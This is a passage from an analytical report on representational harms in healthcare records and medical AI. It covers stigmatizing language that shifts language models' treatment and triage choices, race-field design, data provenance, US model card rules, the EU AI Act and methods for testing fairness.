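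Surveys of avoided care leave the same doubt, because the mistreatment that patients fear can be much more than a wrong pronoun. In South Africa, *Exploring healthcare experiences of transgender people in the Jabula Uzibone study* found that 191 of 667 participants (29%) had at some time avoided care they needed because they feared mistreatment as a transgender person. Among those who had recently seen a provider, 10% reported disrespect, 8% harassment and 5% a refusal of care.

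*Cross-sectional analysis of delays in care and interactions with healthcare providers* used a large national sample and found that the odds of delaying care because of nervousness about seeing a provider were three times as high for transgender and gender-diverse people as for cisgender men. Transgender and gender-diverse people were more likely than cisgender men to report eight of the nine reasons for delay, but they were more likely than cisgender women to report just two of the nine. Part of the contrast with men may therefore have little to do with being transgender. The study also notes that nervous patients may fear a bad diagnosis more than disrespect from staff.

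None of these findings measures the effect of misgendering alone. *Transgender Noninclusive Healthcare and Delaying Care Because of Fear* likewise defines noninclusive care broadly, as a provider's lack of competence, attention or initiative. It is also an inference, although a plausible one, that a wrong entry in the sex field leads a receptionist to call a patient "Mr." Misgendering patients at random would be unethical, but a group of clinics could add a field for name and pronouns at different times, with the order of clinics chosen at random, and compare how many transgender patients come back with and without it.

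### Effects on other models

The effect of a depiction is far easier to test on a model, because a researcher can change one phrase and hold everything else constant. Huang and colleagues ran this kind of test in May 2026 on nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote a neutral case for each of four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. Then they replaced up to 21 phrases or sentences with versions that expressed doubt or that blamed or maligned the patient. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral case "is insisting" on it in the altered one. They left vital signs and laboratory results unchanged.

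Each model chose among four treatments. For sickle cell pain, the options ranged from ketorolac, a non-opioid, to a large dose of hydromorphone, a strong opioid. The researchers scored the least intensive option 0, the two middle ones 50 and the most intensive 100. Stigmatizing language moved all nine models' choices towards less intensive care. A single such sentence was enough to change decisions, and more sentences had a larger effect. Prompts meant to counter the problem helped only partly.

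The scoring assumes that more treatment is better, which isn't true of every patient with pain or liver disease. Even so, the word "insisting" in a note shouldn't change a model's answer. Some of the replacements, however, also change the medical meaning. One neutral sentence describes a patient who has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and typically needs opioids for them, while the stigmatizing version calls him "narcotic dependent". A model that is less likely to recommend opioids after reading the second version is responding partly to the medical content.

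Huang and colleagues also had the models fill in a questionnaire about how much they liked and respected the patient. The scores fell in every model and scenario. These scores aren't evidence that a model feels anything, and a low score harms nobody unless it affects what the model recommends or writes.

It would be more worrying if the wording led models to overlook patients who were about to get worse. Jarrett and colleagues tested this in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, published in October 2026. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the researchers took real emergency records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts, and paired patients who seemed about equally ill on arrival. They asked three open-source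 models which patient should come first, initially using neutral records and then after adding a detail to the record. With neutral records, the models picked the higher-risk patient much more often than chance.

*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons between pairs of patients, only one of whom had later deteriorated. The comparisons covered 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient who deteriorated as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the model's choice away from them in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. These are the worst results for any model and hospital, and the models varied a lot.

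Stigmatizing phrasing did more damage than neutral phrasing in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. UT Southwestern's examples of the two versions differ in meaning, although Alexander describes the versions as expressing the same idea. "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" describes a patient in treatment, while "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" describes one who may be intoxicated. The gap therefore reflects both stigma and a difference in clinical information. The study's great strength is that it measures errors against real patients' outcomes, without assuming that more care is better.

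Adding a patient's race, language or insurance did not cause consistent harmful shifts. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that race and gender had no significant effect on ChatGPT Health's triage advice, though 960 responses are too few to rule out a small effect. Minimizing the patient's symptoms, by contrast, multiplied the odds of a shift towards less urgent care by 11.7.

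An earlier study by Omar and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, found that a patient's identity alone did change models' recommendations. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) summarizes the study. The researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each with 32 patient backgrounds and the same clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and no further tests for low-income ones. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models also more often directed patients labeled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences.

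The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, an earlier and smaller version of the study, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) found that Black, unhoused, Native American and transgender patients scored only 0.015 to 0.018 higher for triage urgency, on a scale from 0 to 1. An effect that small would be easy to miss, and it gives those patients more priority, so it wouldn't count as a harmful shift in Jarrett and colleagues' test. The largest differences in the earlier version were in mental health assessments, which the triage study didn't examine.

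Those assessments are the best medical example of the fourth premise. Suppose a gay man comes in with stomach pain, and a model recommends a mental health assessment that it would not recommend for anyone else with the same symptoms. He gets every scan and drug he needs, and the assessment as well. But the model has treated his sexual orientation as a symptom, and he may trust the hospital less if he learns why he was referred. That real patients might react this way is an inference, because Omar and colleagues tested only models.

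Their experiment also differs from the argument because "Black" or "gay" on a chart is a true description, so the skew came from associations inside the model. The same is true of an older test by Deb and Rodman, who repeated Hoffman and colleagues' study on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro in March 2024. Gemini Pro accepted 24% of the false statements and GPT-4 accepted 9%. Pain ratings did not differ by race overall, but when models and trainees were analyzed together, false beliefs were associated with lower ratings for Black patients. Both models are long out of date, and the analysis was correlational, like the original.

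### From separate links to a whole chain

No experiment has followed a depiction from a record or model to a patient's health, but the separate results can be combined to estimate roughly how one kind of depiction might affect patients.

Suppose that 20% of the records in one racial group call the patient a frequent visitor, compared with 10% in another. If the label costs high-risk patients their priority in 9.4% of cases, the worst rate in the triage study, the two groups lose out at these rates:

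$$0.20 \times 9.4\% \approx 1.9\%$$

$$0.10 \times 9.4\% \approx 0.9\%$$

The gap is about 9 in every 1,000 patients who are about to deteriorate. It would arise even if the model had no data on race and treated the label identically in both groups. A test that only swaps "Black" for "white" in the record would not detect it.

The 20% and 10% figures are invented, but clinicians do write differently about different groups, as the nursing notes from Boston and New York showed. The estimate also assumes that hospital staff follow the model's ranking. Jarrett and colleagues tested the models on past records, so no clinician could overrule them. Judging by the crisis-line experiment, staff would be more likely to follow the model if it gave instructions on whom to see first than if it only flagged who was at risk.

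## Remedies in what is asked, recorded and documented

Hospitals control the start of this chain because they decide what to ask patients and what to record. But a change that reduces one representational harm can cause another, as Katzman and colleagues found in image tagging. Removing a group's tag is the simplest way to stop software from reifying the group, because the software no longer sorts people into it. This also makes the group's members less visible to anyone who wants to single them out. However, the simplest way to stop erasure is to add the tag and apply it correctly.

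### One field, five designs

The same conflict arises in the race field of a health record. Suppose an Iranian American patient registers at a hospital that uses the 1997 federal list, and the hospital is deciding what to do with the field.

| Design | Effect on reifying | Effect on erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the five races | Patients seem to come in five kinds | She disappears into "White" |
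| Delete the field | The hospital stops sorting patients by race | Every group disappears, including those the hospital could count before |
| Add "Middle Eastern or North African" | The list gains another official boundary, with Iranians and Moroccans on the same side | The hospital counts her, but not as Iranian |
| Add "Iranian" under that heading | The list gains one more boundary | The hospital counts her as Iranian, though a Kurdish Iranian may still not find the right option |
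| Use a blank box | The form implies no fixed set of groups | The record keeps her own words, but she appears in no statistics until someone sorts the answers |

None of the five designs avoids both harms. Katzman and colleagues think the intended use can at least partly determine which harm matters more. Developers of a social media platform might remove a tag that could demean people, while developers of software that describes pictures to blind users might keep it, because leaving a group out would be worse for those users than an occasional wrong tag.

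A hospital has more flexibility than either, because it uses one field for several purposes and can decide on each separately. It can use race to compare a model's errors across groups, and still keep race out of the kidney equation and off the screen at the front desk. This still reifies race to some extent, since readers of a table with one row per race may see the rows as natural kinds. But collecting race by mistake is easier to undo than failing to collect it, because a hospital can hide or delete answers later but would have to go back to every patient for answers it never requested. That is a good reason to ask, except where patients have grounds to fear what others will do with the answers.

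Preventing demeaning language can cause erasure. If a hospital bars its note-summarizing software from mentioning religion, the summaries won't demean a Jehovah's Witness for her faith, but they will also leave out why she refuses blood.

### Letting patients answer

Self-report is the direct remedy for denial of self-identification. Tsalidis and colleagues recommend sending patients a questionnaire before the visit, explaining why the hospital wants the information, and following up personally with anyone who hasn't answered. If a patient is uneasy about telling a clerk, a doctor or nurse can ask instead. Staff should have training and a script, because many clerks avoid the question for fear of giving offense. Tsalidis and colleagues want this training to reach everyone who handles the data, including the technicians who link files from different systems, but they know of no publicly available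 program that a hospital could adopt.

A policy of asking patients their race isn't enough by itself. The New York hospital that Proumen et al. studied had one, and its records still contained the wrong race for some patients.

How multiracial patients are recorded depends at least as much on the form as on the clerk. The clearest evidence for letting people tick several boxes comes from Ouyang and colleagues' study, in which the clinics' records included almost no multiracial patients. A separate "multiracial" option is a poorer solution because it doesn't record which boxes a patient would have ticked, whereas analysts can still group patients who ticked several boxes as "multiracial". Tsalidis and colleagues found both methods among hospitals that were pooling their records.

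Letting patients tick more than one race makes counting harder. If 60 of 100 patients tick only "White", 25 tick only "Black" and 15 tick both, then 75 patients are white and 40 are Black, and the groups add up to 115. Analysts who need a total of 100 will be tempted to move the 15 into a "multiracial" row, which undercounts Black patients just as it undercounts Native Americans.

Free text goes further, since the Dominican patient could have written "Dominican". Someone still has to assign that answer to a category before the hospital can compare groups, and the patient doesn't control that choice. Hospitals can limit the harm by storing the patient's words next to the code, where the patient can see both and object. An online form that suggests matches as the patient types is a good compromise, because it can offer hundreds of options without displaying them all.

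### Finer categories and small numbers

Finer categories address erasure. Tsalidis and colleagues advise hospitals to develop categories that reflect the communities they serve, listen to those communities' objections, and review the list each year against census figures. If every fine category belongs to one federal category, hospitals with different lists can still combine their data at the broader level. Hospitals can convert "Samoan" to "Pacific Islander" later, but not the reverse.

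Small groups then raise a privacy problem, which hospitals usually handle by not publishing small counts. Medicare's rule, for example, prevents researchers from publishing any count from 1 to 10. Hiding one number often isn't enough. Suppose a hospital reports 400 Asian American patients with a disease, of whom 210 are Vietnamese and 183 are Korean, and hides the Hmong count, the only one left. Anyone can work it out:

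$$400 - 210 - 183 = 7$$

The hospital therefore also has to withhold the figure for Korean patients to protect Hmong patients. Pooling two years of data may solve this, since 14 patients would be enough to publish. The hospital can also show the full table to its own safety staff, who need it most, under the same confidentiality rules as the rest of the record. Privacy is usually a reason to restrict what a hospital publishes, but it is a reason not to collect the detail only if the hospital can't keep the records from people who might misuse them.

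The diabetes figures for Asian Americans are good evidence that finer categories reveal differences that matter to doctors, but evidence that hospitals treat patients better as a result is much harder to find.

### Who supplied the answer, and when

A race entry would be far more useful if the record also stated where it came from. For the Dominican patient, such a log might contain these invented entries:

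| Year | Entry | Supplied by | List in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Black or African American | Clerk, by sight | 1997 standard |
| 2023 | African-American | Physician, in a note | None |
| 2026 | Hispanic or Latino; "Dominican" | Patient, online | 2024 standard |

Staff and researchers who want to know how he identifies would use the last line, and anyone studying how doctors perceive patients would use the second. The rule that assigns one ethnicity to each patient in England could give people's own answers priority over the most frequent entry. An imputed race would stay marked as a guess wherever the data went. The log could also distinguish patients who declined to answer from those whom nobody asked. Tsalidis and colleagues report that about a quarter of records in two large American databases had "Unknown" or "Declined to Answer" for race or ethnicity.

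The date and the list guard against what *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) calls descriptor sedimentation. A label that made sense in one time and place settles into a database, and later users treat it as natural and valid everywhere. The meaning of "White", for example, changed between the 1997 and 2024 federal standards.

American record systems already exchange which organization wrote an entry and when, but neither detail shows whether the patient chose the label. Adding a field for this should take little work. However, a clerk who guesses the label can also record it as the patient's answer, so hospitals would have to check a sample of entries with patients.

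Tsalidis and colleagues propose that medical AI software carry a label telling users how hospitals collected the race and ethnicity data behind it and what the data's limits are. The label would not correct anyone's record, but it could stop a hospital from trusting a fairness test whose racial groups were based on clerks' guesses.

### Measuring the cause in place of race

The US National Academies' report *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) recommends that researchers consider at every stage of a project whether they need to use race at all. They should not use it as a stand-in for human biology. Where race stands for something else, such as an exposure, a gene variant or the experience of racism, they should measure that instead if they can. The report doesn't call for dropping race altogether, but researchers who use it should explain why, state how they collected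 it, and justify any decision to merge groups or leave people out, including multiracial people.

This remedy addresses reification, and it works best when the cause is a single gene. Neutrophils are white blood cells that fight bacteria, and laboratories generally treat fewer than 1,500 per microliter as low. People with a variant known as Duffy-null often have fewer without getting more infections. Doctors long called this "benign ethnic neutropenia", but specialists now name it after the variant. About two-thirds of Black Americans are Duffy-null, so a lower normal range for all Black patients would be wrong for the other third, in whom a low count may be a sign of illness. It would also miss Duffy-null patients from the Arabian Peninsula, whom the 1997 standard classifies as white. A blood test for the variant avoids both errors.

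Replacing race in a formula with a score that combines many gene variants would remove a crude category but could still misjudge the same patients. Adebamowo and colleagues cite research in which such scores, derived from people of European ancestry, were on average several times more accurate for Europeans than for people of African ancestry.

Exposures are harder to measure than single genes. To replace race in lung-function testing, a laboratory might need to know what air the patient breathed as a child, and the patient's current address is a poor guide to that. If researchers drop race and measure the exposure badly, part of the difference between groups stays unexplained, and readers may again attribute it to biology.

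Sometimes researchers should measure what patients report. Black patients with knee arthritis tend to have more pain than white patients whose X-rays get the same severity grade from radiologists, which can make their pain look exaggerated. Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a model on knee X-rays to predict patients' pain ratings rather than radiologists' grades. The model's scores accounted for 43% of the racial gap in pain, while the standard grades accounted for 9%. Much of the unexplained pain came from problems in the knees that the standard grades had missed. Adebamowo and colleagues cite the study as an example of better representation revealing an inequity.

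None of this helps when the cause is how others treat someone because of their race, since researchers then have to measure race as others see it.

### Documenting datasets for other users

Most developers did not collect the data they use, so they depend on someone else's description of it. The STANDING Together recommendations, published in December 2024 by a project involving more than 350 people from 58 countries, set out what that description should contain. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for people who document health datasets and 11 are for those who use them. People who publish a dataset should state which groups it includes, how each patient's group was determined, what is missing and why, and any known biases. Developers should identify in advance the groups their tool might harm, test it on them, and report the results and any remaining doubts.

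The recommendations count failing to report limitations as a limitation, since every dataset has some. This gives publishers a reason to disclose them, because a dataset with documented gaps should then look better than one with none mentioned. The agreement of 350 people is evidence that the advice is reasonable, but testing whether it works would require comparing models built with and without such documentation.

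Adebamowo and colleagues add a question about whether the data are fit for a particular use. They define *representational veracity* as the extent to which stored data still represent people accurately and responsibly at the point of use, and not only when someone collected them. A reviewer looks at four things:

- **Provenance:** whether anyone can reconstruct how the data reached their present form.
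- **Descriptors:** whether labels and categories still stand for what users take them to mean.
- **Authorization:** whether the permission under which people gave the data covers the new use.
- **Community:** whether the people described can challenge or shape that use.

A good result on one does not make up for a bad result on another. For example, perfect records of where a race label came from don't justify using it as a measure of muscle mass.

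The paper turns these into ten questions for journal editors and ethics committees. One is what role each social category plays in a study: biological, exposure, structural, resource-allocation or equity-monitoring. For example, the 2009 kidney equation used race in a biological role, while a fairness audit uses it for equity monitoring. Another is whether a negative label means that a patient is healthy or only that nobody tested her. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors test 80 of the sick people in one group and 40 in the other. The records would then show rates of 8% and 4%, and a model trained on them would predict that the second group is half as likely to be ill. An audit against the same records would not reveal this error.

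All ten questions would apply only to studies that make claims about groups, fairness, public health, clinical use or use in new populations. If the data can't support a claim, the first remedy is to narrow the claim. Rejection is for cases such as a risk score proposed for a population where it is already known to fail.

The paper is a viewpoint, and the researchers tried their framework only on published cases they chose. They also overstate how much it adds. They argue that a conventional validity check would have approved the program that used health spending to predict patients' needs. That is true if the check is whether spending measures the use of care, but the program would have failed a check of whether spending measures need, which was its purpose. The questions are still useful because editors can add them to a review form now, and committees that concentrate on consent and privacy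 may not be asking them.

### Collective control of Indigenous data

Detailed documentation makes data easier to reuse, and reuse is what worried groups like the Havasupai after researchers reused their blood. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019 in response to this concern. They complement the earlier FAIR principles, under which scientists make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, by addressing who decides where data go and who benefits.

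In a health record, CARE would matter most for a field such as tribal affiliation. Adding the field reduces erasure, but it also lets a researcher publish findings about one small tribe without its members' agreement. Under CARE, the hospital would collect the affiliation, and the tribe's own authorities would have a say in each new use. This would give the group control similar to what self-identification gives a person.

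Studies in Nigeria, cited by Adebamowo and colleagues, suggest that consent at the time of collection isn't enough. Participants in biobanks, which store blood and tissue for research, had strong preferences about sharing samples, getting results back and how long their permission should last. Among people whose samples went into an international genetic reference collection, broad consent lasted only where researchers kept the community involved. CARE has no legal force of its own, so it binds a hospital only through a contract, a funder's condition or a law. A tribe also may not know that a hospital hundreds of miles away holds its members' data.

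### The end of the US model card

For almost two years, a 2023 American rule has required documentation for predictive tools built into certified record software. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) lists new demographic and social data among the rule's main requirements. According to a blog post, Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from January 2025 a tool such as a sepsis alert had to come with 31 pieces of information, often called a model card. These included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and what risks were known.

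For representational harm, the useful items on the card were whether the tool took race, ethnicity, sex or gender identity as an input, and how well its training data represented the groups. The card did not have to state who had assigned those labels, so a hospital could learn that 12% of the training patients were Black without learning whether the patients had identified themselves that way or clerks had labeled them.

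The final rule of October 2026 abolishes the card. Pennic reports that the rule also ends developers' duties to keep the information up to date and to manage their tools' risks, including by watching for declining performance. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

ONC, the agency responsible, argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that the cost discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some said the cards' main readers had always been the hospital teams that choose and monitor software, not clinicians. If both sides are right about who read the cards, low use by clinicians is a weak reason to abolish them. Supporters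 have no evidence that the cards made any tool less biased, though two years was hardly long enough to find out.

The appeal to other regulators is the least convincing part. Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. That leaves the nondiscrimination rule, which requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age or disability. Hospitals keep this duty, but developers, who know the answer, no longer have to give it. Hospitals can still demand the 31 items in their contracts, and again with every update, though a small rural hospital probably can't insist on this the way a large hospital system might.

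### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

In Europe, checking a model for bias is often difficult because the law restricts the data needed. The EU's data protection law puts racial or ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation among its "special categories", which organizations may process only on specific grounds. Sex and age are not on that list, so comparing a model's results for men and women has been legally simpler than comparing its results across ethnic groups.

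The AI Act originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, have widened that exception in a new Article 4a. For high-risk systems, the processing must be strictly necessary. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, developers may use such data only if synthetic or anonymized data would not suffice, and they must limit reuse, apply up-to-date security and delete the data once the bias is corrected. Article 4a also covers developers of other systems and deployers, the organizations that use AI, which could include hospitals. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities asked for tight limits in January 2026, when the change was still a proposal.

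The condition on synthetic data needs careful handling in medicine, because a developer who tests a model on patients generated by another model could easily miss stereotypes that the two share. GPT-4, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, for example, all generated too many Black patients. This risk is a strong argument that real data are necessary. The deletion rule is a bigger problem, because bias can return when a developer updates the model or a hospital's patients change, and testing for it again requires the kind of data that the developer has deleted.

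The Act's permission to use ethnicity data also applies before the duty it was meant to support. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for one large class of these systems, which includes emergency triage software, now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. Until then, the Act allows developers to use ethnicity data to look for bias in a triage model but doesn't require them to look. Article 4a also doesn't supply the data. French hospitals, for example, don't routinely record ethnicity, so a developer there would first have to ask the patients.

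## Tests and remedies for models

A developer who has permission to use ethnicity data still has to decide what to measure. Katzman and colleagues sorted researchers' methods for testing image-tagging software into five kinds, all of which also work on medical AI.

| Method | What the tester does | Health example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting problem outputs | Looks for words or claims listed in advance as unacceptable | Physicians checked chatbots' answers for debunked claims about race |
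| Comparing distributions | Compares how often groups appear, or what the model writes about each | The vignette tests compared invented patients with real ones |
| Comparing accuracy | Measures errors separately for each group | Researchers compared kidney equations with direct measurements in Black patients and others |
| Changing one detail | Alters one fact and looks for a different output | Omar and colleagues gave models the same emergency cases with 32 patient backgrounds |
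| Inspecting the internals | Examines the numbers inside the model | A tester tries to predict patients' race from the internal numbers of a model that looks for pneumonia on X-rays |

The X-ray example is invented, but researchers have run the other four tests.

Counting works only for problems that someone has listed in advance. *Same child, different risk* scored seven chatbots' advice on childhood obesity. It checked for stigmatizing language only in answers to questions that mentioned no demographic group, and every answer passed. But when the researchers asked which of two children was at higher risk, most of the chatbots chose Black and Hispanic children over white ones on most topics.

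High accuracy can also hide a harm. If a program guessed patients' race from photographs and always matched the race a clerk had recorded, it would have no measured errors in any group, but it would still reinforce the idea that anyone can see a person's race.

Katzman and colleagues report that when researchers find a group's identity encoded in the internals of a model that isn't meant to detect it, they take this as a sign that the model relies on that identity. This is weak evidence for X-ray models, because the images contain cues to race anyway and a model can encode them without using them in its diagnosis. To check whether the model uses them, a tester would have to alter the encoded information and see whether the diagnosis changes.

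None of the methods identifies which harm occurred. Suppose a tester changes "Irish American" to "Samoan" in a patient's notes, and the model's output changes. A different estimate of kidney function would reify race, and a new warning about missed appointments would stereotype Samoans. Calling the patient's pain exaggerated would be demeaning. A summary that kept "Irish American" but changed "Samoan" to "Asian" would erase the group. The test would register all four only as a changed output, so Katzman and colleagues ask researchers to name the harm they mean to measure and to use several methods.

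Combining the results into one score would hide differences between harms. Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky (2024), in *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness*, note that a model can rise in a ranking by improving on one harm while getting worse on another. They also warn that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions don't necessarily predict what it will write freely, which matters for software that drafts notes.

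### Harms that testers don't think of

Testers have to think of a harm before they can choose a way to test for it. In their study of storytelling, Zhao and colleagues asked 45 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, to describe how a consumer health application could do harm. A third did this straight away. Another third first read two stories about the application, one with a good outcome and one with a bad one, and the rest first explored such stories in a discussion with simulated experts. The table lists stereotyping, demeaning, erasure, reification and alienation as representational harms.

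| Preparation | Harms named | Representational harms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 2 (3%) |
| Stories | 69 | 12 (17%) |
| Stories and discussion | 68 | 12 (18%) |

No respondent named denial of self-identification, although the researchers had a category for it. Their figure of 79.1% for answers about privacy and well-being also includes answers about losing a service or benefit. Privacy and well-being alone made up 55% of the answers from people who had read no stories.

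Stories seem to help, but they may have done so by supplying the answer. The researchers had a language model write them and asked it for scenarios with "stereotyped predictions", especially around race and gender. The numbers are also small, and the two people who categorized the responses agreed only moderately.

### When an answer should change

The most common fairness test for language models changes the patient's group and checks that the answer stays the same. This test is right for some medical questions. If a patient asks what a creatinine result means for their kidneys, changing "white" to "Black" should not change the answer.

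For other questions, a chatbot can pass the same test by giving a wrong answer. Suppose a 30-year-old man asks whether he needs cervical screening. The answer is no if he has never had a cervix, but it should change to yes if he adds that he is a trans man who still has one. A chatbot that tells both men they don't need screening passes the test, and the trans man goes unscreened. The test works better on general questions such as "Who needs screening?", because "anyone with a cervix" is a correct answer whoever asks.

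In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests for language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They wrote eight new sets with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Half the questions involve a real difference between groups. One asks which a shop may forbid a job applicant to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to accommodate religious practice. In the other half, the correct answer is to treat the groups alike.

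Two scores summarize the results:

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{\text{correct group chosen}}{\text{questions where groups differ}}$$

$$\text{contextual awareness} = \frac{\text{correct group chosen}}{\text{correct group chosen} + \text{differences claimed where there are none}}$$

Suppose a model picks the correct group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where groups differ, and answers that they differ in 200 of the 1,000 questions where they don't. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. Random guessing scores one third on both measures.

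Wang and colleagues tested ten models. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b were the fairest by older measures, scoring 0.95 to 1, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models reported fewer false differences but were no better at identifying real ones.

The study shows that a near-perfect score on the usual tests is no evidence that a model would get the screening question right. It can't be used to estimate how often a current chatbot would get that question wrong, because it tested models from late 2024 and its questions leave out medical reasons for treating groups differently.

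### A toolbox for medical answers

The most thorough attempt to build such tests for medicine is *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, by Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024). It contains seven datasets with 4,619 entries, most of them designed to provoke a biased answer.

| Dataset | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| OMAQ | 182 | Questions that often contain an openly biased claim |
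| EHAI | 300 | Well-meant questions related to US health disparities |
| FBRT-Manual | 150 | Questions people wrote after studying a model's failures |
| FBRT-LLM | 3,558 | Variations that the model wrote on questions it had handled badly |
| TRINDS | 106 | Questions about tropical diseases |
| CC-Manual | 123 pairs | Questions that differ in one detail, written by people |
| CC-LLM | 200 pairs | Similar pairs, written by the model |

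The researchers put the questions to Google's Med-PaLM 2, using only a sample of 661 from the largest set. Eleven physicians and nine experts in health equity then checked the answers for six forms of bias: inaccuracy for some groups, leaving out a group's experience, stereotyping, ignoring social causes of inequality, accepting a biased premise, and withholding information or opportunities. Denial of self-identification wasn't among them, though raters could add other forms in a comment.

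The physicians reported bias in 14.1% of the answers across the seven datasets, and the equity experts in 12.6%. The equity experts reported bias in 3.0% of answers to ordinary health questions. The two groups differed much more on a mixed set of 240 ordinary and provocative questions, where physicians reported bias in 7.8% of ratings and equity experts in 22.0%. A group of 262 members of the American public also rated answers from that set and reported bias more often than either professional group. Within the public group, younger people reported more bias than older people, and Black people more than white people.

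Pfohl and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that physicians may look first for biological explanations, equity experts for social ones, and the public for what matches their own lives. Whatever the reason, a developer could more than halve a model's measured bias on the mixed set by hiring physicians instead of equity experts to rate its answers.

All the raters may have missed many biased answers. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the myth that Black and white patients' skin differs in thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts marked the answer as biased. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended kidney calculators with a race correction. If one rater in five notices such an error, a single rater misses it 80% of the time, and three raters all miss it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Most answers had only one rating from each professional group.

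For the paired questions, the toolbox has raters decide first whether the two ideal answers differ, then whether the model's answers do, and finally whether the pair shows bias. Changing a patient's race in a kidney calculation shouldn't change the answer, for example, but moving a patient with a fever to another country may change the most likely diagnosis. Physicians reported bias in 12.7% of the hand-written pairs and equity experts in 18.3%. Where the ideal answers were the same, raters found more bias if the model's answers differed. Where the ideal answers differed, the similarity of the model's answers had no clear relation to the raters' verdicts. The method therefore seems better at detecting unwanted differences than unwanted similarities, such as a chatbot giving the trans man the standard answer for men.

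### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have mostly compared distributions or changed one detail, and they usually find bias. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* cites a 2025 review in which 22 of 24 studies reported demographic bias. That count doesn't measure how large the bias was, and researchers who find no bias may be less likely to publish.

Such results can be hard to interpret, as in the childhood obesity study published in August 2026. The researchers described to seven chatbots two ten-year-olds who differed in one characteristic, stated that "all other conditions are equal", and asked which child was more likely to become obese. The chatbots chose the child from the low-income household in 40 of 42 decisions. When one child lived in a city and the other in the countryside, Western models tended to choose the rural child and Chinese models the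 urban one.

Obesity is more common among poorer children, and among Black and Hispanic children in the United States. But if all other conditions are equal, the two children eat the same food, sleep the same hours and live on equally safe streets. Race could then affect obesity through very little except biology, so a chatbot that chooses the Black child has made an essentialist claim if it took the question literally. It may instead have ignored the requirement that other conditions be equal and reported the national statistics. The test can't distinguish these two possibilities, but asking the chatbot to explain its choice would help.

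In their May 2026 study of stigmatizing language, Huang and colleagues wrote each case for 128 different patients, varying name, age, gender and, except in the sickle cell cases, race. These changes affected the nine models' treatment choices far less than the stigmatizing phrases in the record did. A test that only swaps identities would therefore miss the larger problem of wording, as it would with the "frequent visitor" label.

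### Instructions and step-by-step reasoning

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. Wang and colleagues tried four such prompts on three of the larger models in their study, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation then answered that neither sex was. One of the prompts states that it is "NOT legal to take into account ANY protected characteristics". Sex is a protected characteristic, so a medical chatbot that followed this prompt literally couldn't take sex into account when advising patients on cervical screening.

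Huang and colleagues tested two remedies for stigmatizing language, using the most affected model for each of their four conditions. Letting the model reason step by step before choosing a treatment reduced the shift toward less intensive care but didn't remove it. The benefit shrank as the notes contained more stigmatizing sentences, and it almost disappeared for Google's Gemini in the cirrhosis case. In the other remedy, self-correction, the model rewrote the note in neutral language and then made its decision from the new version. This worked less well than reasoning, apparently because the models failed to detect much of the language that influenced them. Neither method improved the models' scores much on the questionnaire about liking and respecting the patient. The paper plots the improvements but doesn't give numbers for them. Results from the most affected model for each condition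 also may not apply to other models.

Reasoning may instead strengthen stereotypes when a model invents patients, as Docking and colleagues suspected, although their study couldn't prove it. Both could be true, because a model reasoning about an existing patient can check the doctor's tone against the blood tests, while a model inventing a patient has little to draw on except its own associations.

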